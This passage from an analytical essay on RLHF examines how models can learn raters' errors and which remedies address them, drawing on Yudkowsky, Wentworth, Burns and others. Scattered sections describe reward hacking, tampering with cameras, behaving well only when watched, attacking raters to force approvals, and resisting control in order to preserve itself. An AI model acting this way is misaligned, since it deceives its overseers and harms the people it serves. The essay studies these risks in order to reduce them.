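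If the guidelines told raters to prefer a refusal whenever a request sounded dangerous, the models learned what their developers had asked for, and the mistake was in the instructions. If raters would instead have found it absurd to refuse help with killing a Linux process, the reward model generalised badly from the word "kill", which could easily happen if the data contained few harmless uses of it. Gaps in the data also contributed to the evasive replies that Bai and colleagues reported.

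Developers could separate these explanations by running the model without its system prompt and filters, then asking raters to compare any remaining refusals with helpful answers, using the original guidelines. If the raters preferred the refusals, that would suggest the guidelines caused them, rather than the reward model.

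## Does a more capable model learn the intended goal or the raters' judgement?

A more capable model could learn either the intended goal or the raters' judgement. A model that understands newspapers well enough to distinguish a postponed tram line from a cancelled one is better able to learn what developers mean by an accurate summary, but also to predict which summaries will satisfy someone who has not read the article. Ratings reward both abilities, which lead to different summaries only where raters are wrong.

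Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects a more capable model to learn the raters' judgement, including its errors. In point 20 of his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns those errors too. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Tyre and Wentworth quote the point in full and debate whether it holds.

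### Two ways to predict a rating

Part of Yudkowsky's point is simple statistics, since a model that predicts ratings better also better predicts any errors the raters share. But the statistics don't determine how the model makes its predictions, or therefore how it will rate outputs unlike any it has seen.

In a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization", Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, described two ways a system could learn to label videos from a person's examples. It could learn to predict the label that the person would give, or it could learn how descriptions relate to videos, in roughly the way the person's own brain does. Both systems would label ordinary videos of apples correctly. But if a video showed only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labelled it "apple", the second system would not give that label, while the first might, because it predicts that the person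 would take the money. Christiano thought that a search for simple programs would tend to find the first kind of system, and a search for small circuits the second.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will record and is used to choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine while the real outcome is terrible. The model may well contain information about the tampering, but getting it to report this is hard, because people who see only the footage will reward whichever answer matches it.

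Honest reporting may still generalise better than good decision-making. A comment on the proposal *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* argues that a model's ability to translate its internal vocabulary into ordinary language could more plausibly carry over to new cases than a habit of deciding correctly. If so, developers could rely on generalisation for factual reports and use the reported facts to supervise harder decisions.

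### How much data reveals the raters' errors?

In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth suggests that noise in the ratings could be an advantage. He observes that neural networks trained only to predict their data often develop a simple internal signal for concepts such as "tree", and he gives about a 70% chance that such networks would also form a simple representation of human values. Training on human feedback might then lead the network to use that representation, because it already explains most of the feedback.

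For this to work, the data has to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal the process that produced the ratings. Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gives the plan a 10% to 20% chance of working if the representation exists, and about a 10% chance overall. He expects it to fail mainly by producing systems that appear to work but don't.

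We can get a feel for the window by imagining an ideal learner that weighs three accounts of how raters choose between summaries:

- They choose at random.
- They pick the better summary 70% of the time.
- They pick the better summary 70% of the time, except in misleading pairs, where the worse summary is more fluent. There they pick the better one only 40% of the time.

The third account is true, and 5% of pairs are misleading. Simpler accounts seem more plausible before any data arrives, so the learner initially treats the second account as a thousand times less likely than the first, and the third as a million times less likely than the second. The table shows how many comparisons it typically takes for each account to become more likely than the one before it, along with two variations.

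| Raters' accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Share of misleading pairs | Comparisons needed to learn that quality matters | Comparisons needed to learn the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 5% | 100 | 1,400 |
| 55% | 45% | 5% | 1,700 | 14,000 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.1% | 80 | 72,000 |

Wentworth's window lies between the last two figures in each row, where the learner's leading hypothesis is that raters reward quality and are otherwise just careless. Noisier ratings postpone the window's end, as he suggests, but they postpone its beginning by a larger proportion. Making the error rarer helps far more. Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would take the learner well past the window in the first two rows but leave it just inside the window in the third.

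Misleading pairs may not stay rare, though. Training the policy makes overrated outputs common, so if developers then collect ratings of the new outputs, misleading pairs become common in the data too.

Capability changes the starting odds, because a model that has read much of the internet has probably already learned what convinces a hurried reader and how people's stated values differ from their actual ones. If the exception starts out only a thousand times less likely, about 700 comparisons are enough to reveal it instead of 1,400. But the same reading should also make accuracy easier to recognise, and real networks do not weigh hypotheses this neatly. The calculation gives no reason to expect either effect to be larger.

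### From wrong ratings to serious harm

It is not obvious why a model that learns the raters' judgement would cause anyone's death, and Tyre opens the dialogue with this doubt. A reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should lead to slightly worse results in some places.

Wentworth agrees that small errors are fine, provided they are small everywhere. Suppose ratings never differ from the intended goal by more than half a point. The best output is rated at most half a point too low, and the highest-rated output at most half a point too high, so choosing the highest-rated output loses at most one point compared with the best one. The ceiling model has no such limit, because the gap between rating and goal keeps growing with surface appeal.

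Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he set out to read as many pages a day as possible, and he drifted towards lighter books. He attributes this to ordinary imprecision in the measure, not to entering unfamiliar territory. But page counts were a reasonable guide only among the sort of books he had been reading before, and a poor one for light books, so the example fits Wentworth's condition better than Tyre allows.

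Wentworth thinks human ratings are badly wrong in many situations. For example, queues take up 95% of his time at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of the visit. He thinks such errors could become dangerous if a model has internal concepts of both human happiness and the process that produces its ratings, and plans its actions to serve one of them. Whenever the two conflict in training, planning for high ratings earns more reward, so training favours a model that plans for ratings. Once deployed, the model has far more options. Depending on what it takes the rating process to be, it might stage the scenes the raters see, force them to press the approval button, or fill a database with approvals.

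Tyre expects training to prevent a model from attacking its raters, since they would heavily penalise one that attacked simulated raters. Wentworth replies that a model that understood its training well would know that real people were watching the simulation and would mark it down for an attack there. If it attacked the real raters, no one would be left to give it a bad rating. It would therefore behave well in the simulation and badly outside it, even without a long-term plan to deceive.

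The order of learning might also matter. Tyre thinks a model would learn simple lessons such as "don't hurt people" long before it had a detailed picture of its raters, and that some of these lessons could survive. He acknowledges that his argument awkwardly requires the model to generalise far enough to avoid new ways of hurting people, but not so far that it sees every lesson as a fact about what raters reward.

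They also disagree about how such a system would think. Wentworth makes the "very rough claim" that a system is generally intelligent only to the extent that it plans using internal concepts. Tyre answers that GPT-4 already seemed fairly general and was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. By the end, Tyre accepts the argument only as a good guess, because he expects advanced systems to surprise everyone.

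Wentworth's claim that pursuing ratings earns more reward is true by definition wherever ratings and values conflict. How much this matters depends on how often they conflict in training, which varies greatly between tasks. The experiments on sycophancy and misleading arguments give little support to the further claim that a model would come to plan with high ratings as its goal, because selection for high ratings can produce both behaviours in a model that has no concept of a rater. Wentworth also notes that point 20 only covers what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training would produce such a system.

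Tyre and Wentworth agree that the problem would mostly disappear if raters knew everything, because ratings and values would then never conflict in training. Even so, the model might have learned to pursue either ratings or values, and the two could diverge later. Tyre suggests a weaker condition, in which raters know everything the model knows. Wentworth thinks this might be enough to keep ratings from being lethal, though other problems would remain.

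### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can do very well even when their training labels are unreliable, which we might not expect if shared errors were as easy to learn as Yudkowsky suggests. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data in which randomly chosen labels far outnumbered reliable ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network given 100 random labels for every reliable one still classified 91% of new digits correctly. Another network, given 10 random labels for every reliable one, reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

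If a picture of a 3 is given 100 random labels, each digit will appear about 10 times. Adding one reliable label brings the count for "3" to about 11, so the correct label is the most common even though most of the labels are wrong. As the network trains, adjustments from the random labels roughly cancel, while those from the reliable labels add up.

This cancellation works better with larger datasets. With 10 random labels for each reliable one, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, and with 50 they needed 10,000. More powerful networks were also less affected by the noise. At the highest noise level, a perceptron, the simplest network tested, reached only 40% accuracy.

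The researchers then made some wrong labels more common than others, using 20 noisy labels for each reliable one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. They stopped where the two were equally common. If they had gone further, the wrong label's adjustments would have added up instead, just as adding raters to a majority vote makes it more reliably wrong when most raters share an error.

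In an online argument about point 20, one participant took this experiment as evidence against Yudkowsky, because labelling a fixed share of 1s as 7s is a compact and predictable error, yet it barely harms the network's accuracy. Another participant replied that a network trained on data where 20% of 1s are labelled "7" will give "7" about a 20% probability when shown a 1. It still answers "1", because its answer is the label with the highest probability. The errors that matter for point 20 are those that most raters make.

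The reply seems right about the experiment, but it also limits how much the experiment supports Yudkowsky. No item had a wrong label that was more common than the right one, so the experiment could not show how readily networks learn a wrong label when it is the more common one.

 

The right label must also be the most common one within each kind of item. In Rolnick and colleagues' data, the noise depended at most on which digit an image showed, never on the individual image, so there was no group of unusual 3s for which a wrong label was more common than "3". Raters, by contrast, may choose the right summary in 95% of comparisons and still mostly choose wrongly when the false one is more fluent. The researchers stress that their results concern noise not designed to mislead. Policy training has an effect similar to deliberately misleading noise, because it selects for outputs that raters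 misjudge.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied errors that depend on the item by using small language models in place of fallible human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the small model's mistakes. They also trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling on the student's performance.

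Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers scores 100%. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

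| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting human choices between ChatGPT's replies | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

In nearly every setting, the student outperformed the model that supplied its training labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. This is close to what Wentworth hoped for in 2020. But greater capability did not consistently help, since larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less on chess.

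The weakest results came from reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" answers in this task were people's actual choices, so learning the raters' shared errors would have raised a student's score. The task measures how well a student recovers the raters' judgement (H) from a poor imitation of it, but not how well the student recovers the intended goal (U).

### Why more training made some students worse

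When the performance gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the correct answers often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. Burns and colleagues call this overfitting to weak supervision. They distinguish it from classic overfitting because the student was learning its supervisor's mistakes and had not yet had a chance to memorise repeated examples. More data reduces classic overfitting, but they expect that simple training on unlimited weak labels would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

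The rise and fall in accuracy resembles Wentworth's window, in which a model learns the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. When the models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising throughout the run, so the window stayed open.

Finding the best point to stop training required the correct answers. On the language benchmarks, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked recovered 5 points more, so developers who had only the weak labels would have missed most of the benefit.

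*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in theory and in experiments with language models. It finds that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. The supervisor also needs to be well calibrated, meaning it should be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Raters who feel sure that a fluent but false summary is accurate do not meet this requirement.

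The same work proves that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 on some scale and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. If the student copies its supervisor exactly, the guaranteed improvement is zero. The ability to represent the supervisor's mistakes may therefore be a disadvantage, but the theorem gives only a minimum improvement and does not show that more capable students will copy more.

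### How many errors did the students copy?

Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some wrong answers. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, they share a wrong answer on at least 15%.

In the online argument about point 20, one participant used rough readings from the paper's graphs to estimate how much copying the supervisor's errors had lowered the student's accuracy. The supervisor was right on about 60% of the language questions. The student disagreed with it on a tenth of these, so it was wrong on 6% of all questions. On the 40% that the supervisor got wrong, the student gave the same answer about 70% of the time, which added errors on another 28% of all questions. The participant attributed all of the 28% to copying and concluded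 that the supervisor's errors were already the main obstacle to better performance.

Someone else objected that this assumes the student would otherwise have answered all those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for both models. The benchmarks also allowed only two answers, so whenever both models are wrong they agree, even if neither learned the mistake from the other.

Comparing the student with a ceiling model, the same model trained on correct answers, shows how much of the student's error comes from the weak labels. The student's estimated accuracy is 66%. If the ceiling model reached 85%, it would still be wrong on 15% of questions, so the weak labels would account for the other 19 points of the student's 34% error rate. The student would then have recovered 24% of the gap. If the ceiling were 75%, the weak labels would account for only 9 points.

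A second experiment suggests that the larger figure is more accurate for very unequal models. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example with a ceiling of 85%, that would raise accuracy from 66% to 80%. The student could evidently give much better answers than it did after ordinary training, and the extra term helped mainly by making it agree less with the supervisor's mistakes.

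The participants also disagreed about what happens as student models get larger. Larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' errors, which one participant cited as evidence that capable models learn to ignore those errors. But a larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it would share fewer errors even if it copied its supervisor just as readily. The decline does count against the strongest reading of point 20, that a better learner should reproduce its supervisor's errors more faithfully. Larger students may still fall further short of what they could have achieved, and accuracy dropped most during training when the gap between student and supervisor was widest.

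Human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour, whereas their student models had little reason to learn how a weak language model goes wrong. Their early experiments suggested that students generalise better when the supervisor's errors are harder to imitate. The students' pretraining data also contained many examples of people doing the tasks well, an advantage that a superhuman model would lack. For both reasons, equivalent results with human raters might be less encouraging than the published ones.

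### Do larger models exploit raters more?

The students in these experiments learned from fixed labels. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement-learning stage, in which a policy can discover new outputs that raters misjudge. A model that is slow to copy raters' errors from a dataset could still quickly find outputs that exploit those errors.

The results on policy size are mildly reassuring but only partly relevant, because the judge in both studies was another model. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited a reward model no faster than a smaller one, and Rafailov and colleagues found that their largest models were the least prone to over-optimisation. People who have worked with RLHF reportedly say that larger models find more of the raters' mistakes, but this is hearsay and does not separate the effect of size from changes in training or tasks.

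A direct test would be to train policies of several sizes on ratings from the same people, using questions with known answers. If larger policies exploit raters more, the raters should accept a larger share of those policies' wrong answers. Total approval would not reveal this, because larger policies also give more right answers, which raises approval too.

Capability can make biased ratings more harmful even if it doesn't help a policy exploit them. In the ceiling model, the starting policy had an average quality of 0, and raters stopped noticing improvements above 2. Suppose a more capable policy starts at 1.5, with everything else the same.

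| L | Goal for the original policy | Goal for the more capable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The more capable policy reaches the raters' ceiling at L = 0.5 instead of 2, so it has less to gain from training and starts to get worse sooner. At L = 2, the best setting for the original policy, it has already lost everything it gained from training. At L = 8, training has undone all of its initial advantage.

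If the more capable policy also had a wider range of styles, so that surface appeal varied twice as much among its starting outputs, appeal would grow four times as fast for the same penalty. The goal would then stay at 1.5 until L = 0.5 and fall from there, so training on these ratings would never improve it.

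## Which remedies address rater error, and which only overfitting?

When raters can no longer detect improvements in a policy's outputs, more ratings of the same kind cannot improve the policy. Developers have to help raters notice more or measure quality in some other way. Most standard remedies instead bring the reward model's prediction, R, closer to the rating, H, without narrowing the gap between H and the intended goal, U.

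| Remedy | Overfitting | Distribution shift | Rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ratings of old outputs | Reduce it | Little effect | Average out random errors but not shared ones |
| Ensembles of reward models | Reduce it | Reduce it where the models disagree | No effect where the models agree |
| Fresh ratings of the policy's outputs | Reduce it somewhat | Reduce it | No effect on shared errors |
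| KL penalties and early stopping | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Critiques, debate and hindsight | No direct effect | No direct effect | Reduce errors that come from missing information |
| Checkable rewards | No reward model to overfit | No reward model to mislead | Replace it with gaps in the check |
| Models of rater bias | No direct effect | No direct effect | Reduce biases that developers can identify |

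### Improving the prediction of ratings

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) uses survey research to explain which errors remain at any sample size. Some depend on who answers. People who take part often differ systematically from those who decline, so thumbs-up clicks describe only the people who click, however many are collected. Other errors depend on how people answer, such as a tendency to agree or to choose the first or last item on a list.

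Ensembles make better use of the ratings developers already have. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty when the models disagreed.

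A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 outputs. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average, but the other two methods prevented it.

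Suppose the ratings include too few repetitive summaries to show what raters think of repetition. Five reward models might give it weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, while all of them give surface appeal a weight between 0.45 and 0.55. If developers use the lowest score, each unit of repetition lowers the reward by 0.2, so optimisation no longer favours it. Each unit of appeal still raises the reward by 0.45. The ensemble has removed the error on which the models disagree and kept nearly all of the raters' bias. Coste and colleagues could not have observed this second effect, because the gold model that supplied their labels also scored the results.

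Label smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues tested, acts on the same part of the error as ensembles do. Developers can't learn from either method how raters would judge outputs that nobody has rated, so the direct remedy for distribution shift is to collect fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs.

In the ceiling model with repetition, the policy at L = 10 had learned to repeat itself, which left the human rating at 2.5 and the goal at −2.5. Fresh ratings would teach the reward model that people dislike repetition. Retraining the policy at the same L would then remove the repetition, raising the rating to 4.5 and the goal to −0.5. The goal would still be lower than before any training, because raters would still reward surface appeal.

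### Holding the policy back

KL penalties and early stopping help against every kind of error because they limit how far the policy can exploit it, but they also limit real improvements. In the ceiling model, a stronger penalty reduces surface appeal, and below the ceiling it reduces quality in the same proportion.

Coste and colleagues measured how much a KL penalty reduces performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which reduced performance significantly. With either of the two cautious ensemble methods, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. If the ensemble corrects part of the error, the penalty has less over-optimisation to prevent. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty may prevent very little of it if the errors are heavy-tailed.

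Early stopping based on ratings can end training too late. If the raters' overestimate is still growing when performance on the true goal peaks, the ratings will peak later or never.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true value to customers fell, eventually below zero. A developer who watched only satisfaction would have had no reason to stop. Questions with known answers are a better guide to when to stop, as long as developers keep them out of training and they resemble the model's real work.

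### Helping raters notice more

In the ceiling model, developers can reduce rater error by raising the level at which raters stop noticing improvements in quality or by reducing how much raters reward surface appeal. The table shows the goal value when the ceiling rises from 2 to 4, when the reward for appeal falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and when both happen.

| L | No remedy | Higher ceiling | Weaker bias | Both |
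|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Raising the ceiling doubles the best attainable result, from 1.5 to 3, but only if developers train long enough to reach it. Weakening the bias improves the best result much less, but it also makes overshooting less harmful. Performance on the goal still eventually declines in every column.

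Model-written critiques are an attempt to help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out errors in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one, so that anyone judging a critique would know what it should have found. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

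CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each review. It also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did.

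The researchers then ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

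The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it had flagged half of all the answers, for example, the figure for the whole set would be 12%. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism. But the results still show that raters had missed real faults in data used to train a deployed model.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings, because running the whole process with and without critiques would have been expensive. They warn that critics can introduce consistent biases of their own. If a critic regularly flags a harmless coding style and raters accept those criticisms, the policy will learn to avoid that style. A policy could also learn to write bugs that the critic misses.

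In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. McAleese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped people answer reading-comprehension questions, mostly multiple-choice ones about short science-fiction stories they had not read. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because persuasive arguments had made judges less accurate when a single model argued for its own answer.

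Debate has an advantage when a judge can check the decisive point. If one system claims the council has cancelled the tram line, the other can quote the sentence that gives the new date. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes a harder case, where a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser warns him the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord lacks the background to tell which is right, and to test the claim he would have to mix explosives by following instructions he does not understand.

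### Rating after the consequences

Raters can correct some errors without expertise if they wait to see the outcome. A customer who buys a television because the assistant wrongly said it had 8K resolution will discover the error after unpacking it. In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters give their ratings after this point. A language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome so that no real person has to make a bad purchase, and the rater sees both.

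The simulation does not have to be perfectly accurate. When raters predict an outcome from the conversation, the assistant can improve its rating by making them too optimistic. If a separate simulation that excludes the conversation produces the outcome instead, the assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but not what the product turns out to be.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings. They recruited 200 people to use the models in ten shopping scenarios. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

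| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people liked the two assistants almost equally. An A/B test based on immediate satisfaction would therefore have found no meaningful difference between the assistant that helped customers and the one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

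This is one of the clearest tests of a remedy for rater error, because real people used the assistants and the researchers knew the true product details. But shopping suits the method unusually well, since one fact usually determines whether a purchase was good, and the customer soon learns it. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not use their second rating to penalise an assistant that had talked them out of a suitable product, though the measure of true value counted the missed opportunity.

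### Replacing the raters

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correct results directly. Rodemann and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as an example of training with rule-based rewards. Wen and colleagues' control experiment, which rewarded correctness, supports this approach.

A check can also miss errors. Suppose a model writes correct programs 20% of the time, and a quarter of its wrong programs pass two simple tests. If training rewards every program that passes and eliminates the rest, half of the remaining programs will be correct. If a more thorough set of tests passes only 1% of the wrong programs, the correct share rises to 96%.

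In the exact solution for the optimal policy, this error does not grow with further optimisation. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so their relative odds stay as they were in the starting policy. In practice, training may reinforce whichever way of passing turns up first, such as writing code that handles only the tested cases. Biased raters can do more damage than incomplete tests because they may score a wrong answer above a right one.

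Checkable rewards also don't cover most of what developers use RLHF for. No program can verify that a summary is clear or that advice is tactful. Rodemann and colleagues recommend aligning models with explicit principles where possible, arguing that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. But a written rule is also a proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to rules that omit something valuable, as it does to ratings.

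Another option is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the outputs in place of human raters. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, gives the judging model written principles to apply. AI judges do not tire, and they may draw on information that human raters lack. They also have biases, and because one model can supply every comparison, its errors are more uniform than those of a group of human raters.

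Suppose 60% of human raters prefer the false tram summary, while an AI judge with the same weakness picks it 98% of the time. With β = 0.5, policy training multiplies the false summary's odds by 2.25 if it uses the human ratings and by 2,401 if it uses the AI's. If the judge preferred the accurate summary just as consistently, training would multiply that summary's odds by 2,401 instead, so the choice of judge matters more with AI feedback.

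Liang and colleagues' training runs are an indirect test of AI feedback, because Llama 3.1 70B stood in for the human raters. The assistant trained on Llama's immediate ratings learned to make false claims about products. Using a rater much larger than the assistant did not solve the problem while the rater judged from the same limited information as a person would, but giving it the outcome helped.

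### Correcting the ratings for bias

If developers knew how raters go wrong, they could try to infer the intended goal from the ratings. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how they fall short of it.

They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. In the tram example, raters' choices give the false summary a lead of 0.8. The raters may value it at 0.8 and judge perfectly, or value it at −3 and overestimate it by 3.8. More choices between the two summaries would measure the 0.8 more precisely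 but could not show how much of it is value and how much is error.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and planner together. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds at every step.
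- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails at every step.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation must also record how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer, though the researchers argue for this without proving it. Reversing both what the person wants and how they plan in a sensible explanation produces another that predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

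To get around this, developers need assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These can be as modest as assuming that raters judge better after reading the article. Developers can then compare ratings made with and without it and treat the difference as error. The theorem shows that such an assumption can't be learned from behaviour alone, but it can still be reasonable.

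*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) puts this idea into practice. The standard Bradley-Terry formula treats every comparison as equally reliable. This method gives each one a weight

w = σ(k(θ − D))

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, the lone correct choice then has over six times the pull of the other three together at the start of training.

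The estimate applies to the rater's choice rather than to the question. Discarding every question that tends to provoke bias would also discard the especially informative choices of raters who resisted it.

The researchers tested this on 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, then trained models with 7 billion parameters on the resulting comparisons. Before this training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the adjusted weights raised this to 67.6%, while giving every comparison the same weight lowered it to about 1.8%. Reducing that uniform weight did not help, because most comparisons still favoured the biased answer.

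The method works only for biases that the judging model can recognise. For the 21 types of bias the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with equal weights. For the four types with detection accuracy below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k, and they used 20 labelled examples per bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong.

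It is also unclear how much the simulated human choices contributed. They were wrong three times out of four, while the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of validation pairs. Developers might have done as well by using the judge's verdicts as labels, but the published comparisons with fixed and random weights do not test this. If so, the method is close to AI feedback and has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model decides which of people's stated preferences are real. They defend the method for biases that psychologists have studied for decades, but that defence would not cover a rater who hasn't read the article.

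Shapira and colleagues' correction for sycophancy is another explicit model of a bias, and it depends on outside knowledge in the same way.

### Can developers stop in time without knowing the breaking point?

Maier and colleagues object that no such improvement makes heavy optimisation safe. Because nobody can write the intended goal as a formula, nobody can calculate how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed or where optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what their models can represent.

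The proposal assumes that developers don't know where the breaking point lies, but without some estimate of it they cannot tell how large a margin to leave. Once they have an estimate, they can weigh the risk of stopping too late against what they would lose by stopping too soon. In the ceiling model, a cautious developer who stops at half the best L gets a goal value of 0.75, while one who overshoots to twice the best L gets 1.

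Suppose the developer doesn't know where the raters' ceiling is. Raising L by one adds a point of quality if raters can still see the improvement, but the extra surface appeal lowers quality by a quarter of a point either way. Raising L is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 25% chance that the ceiling is still ahead. If each unit of surface appeal lowered quality by 1.8 points instead of 0.5, the chance would have to be above 90%.

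This reasoning assumes that developers can survive a mistake and correct it. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems for which developers could not. They argue that an increasingly autonomous system would score better by preserving itself and resisting control, so overshooting could be irreversible. If so, a wide margin is sensible even when it sacrifices a lot of quality. But that conclusion depends on a claim about how such systems would behave, which some researchers dispute and the theorems about Goodhart's law do not establish. The paper also notes that those theorems hold only for particular families of distributions.

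Developers can also test for the breaking point as they go. They can notice that customers are returning more televisions, or that fewer answers match the answer key, without having a formula for the whole goal. Such tests fail if training has made the harm hard to see.

### Does RLHF hide the problems that developers need to find?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults and make others fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers eventually get a worse product because nobody sees the remaining faults.

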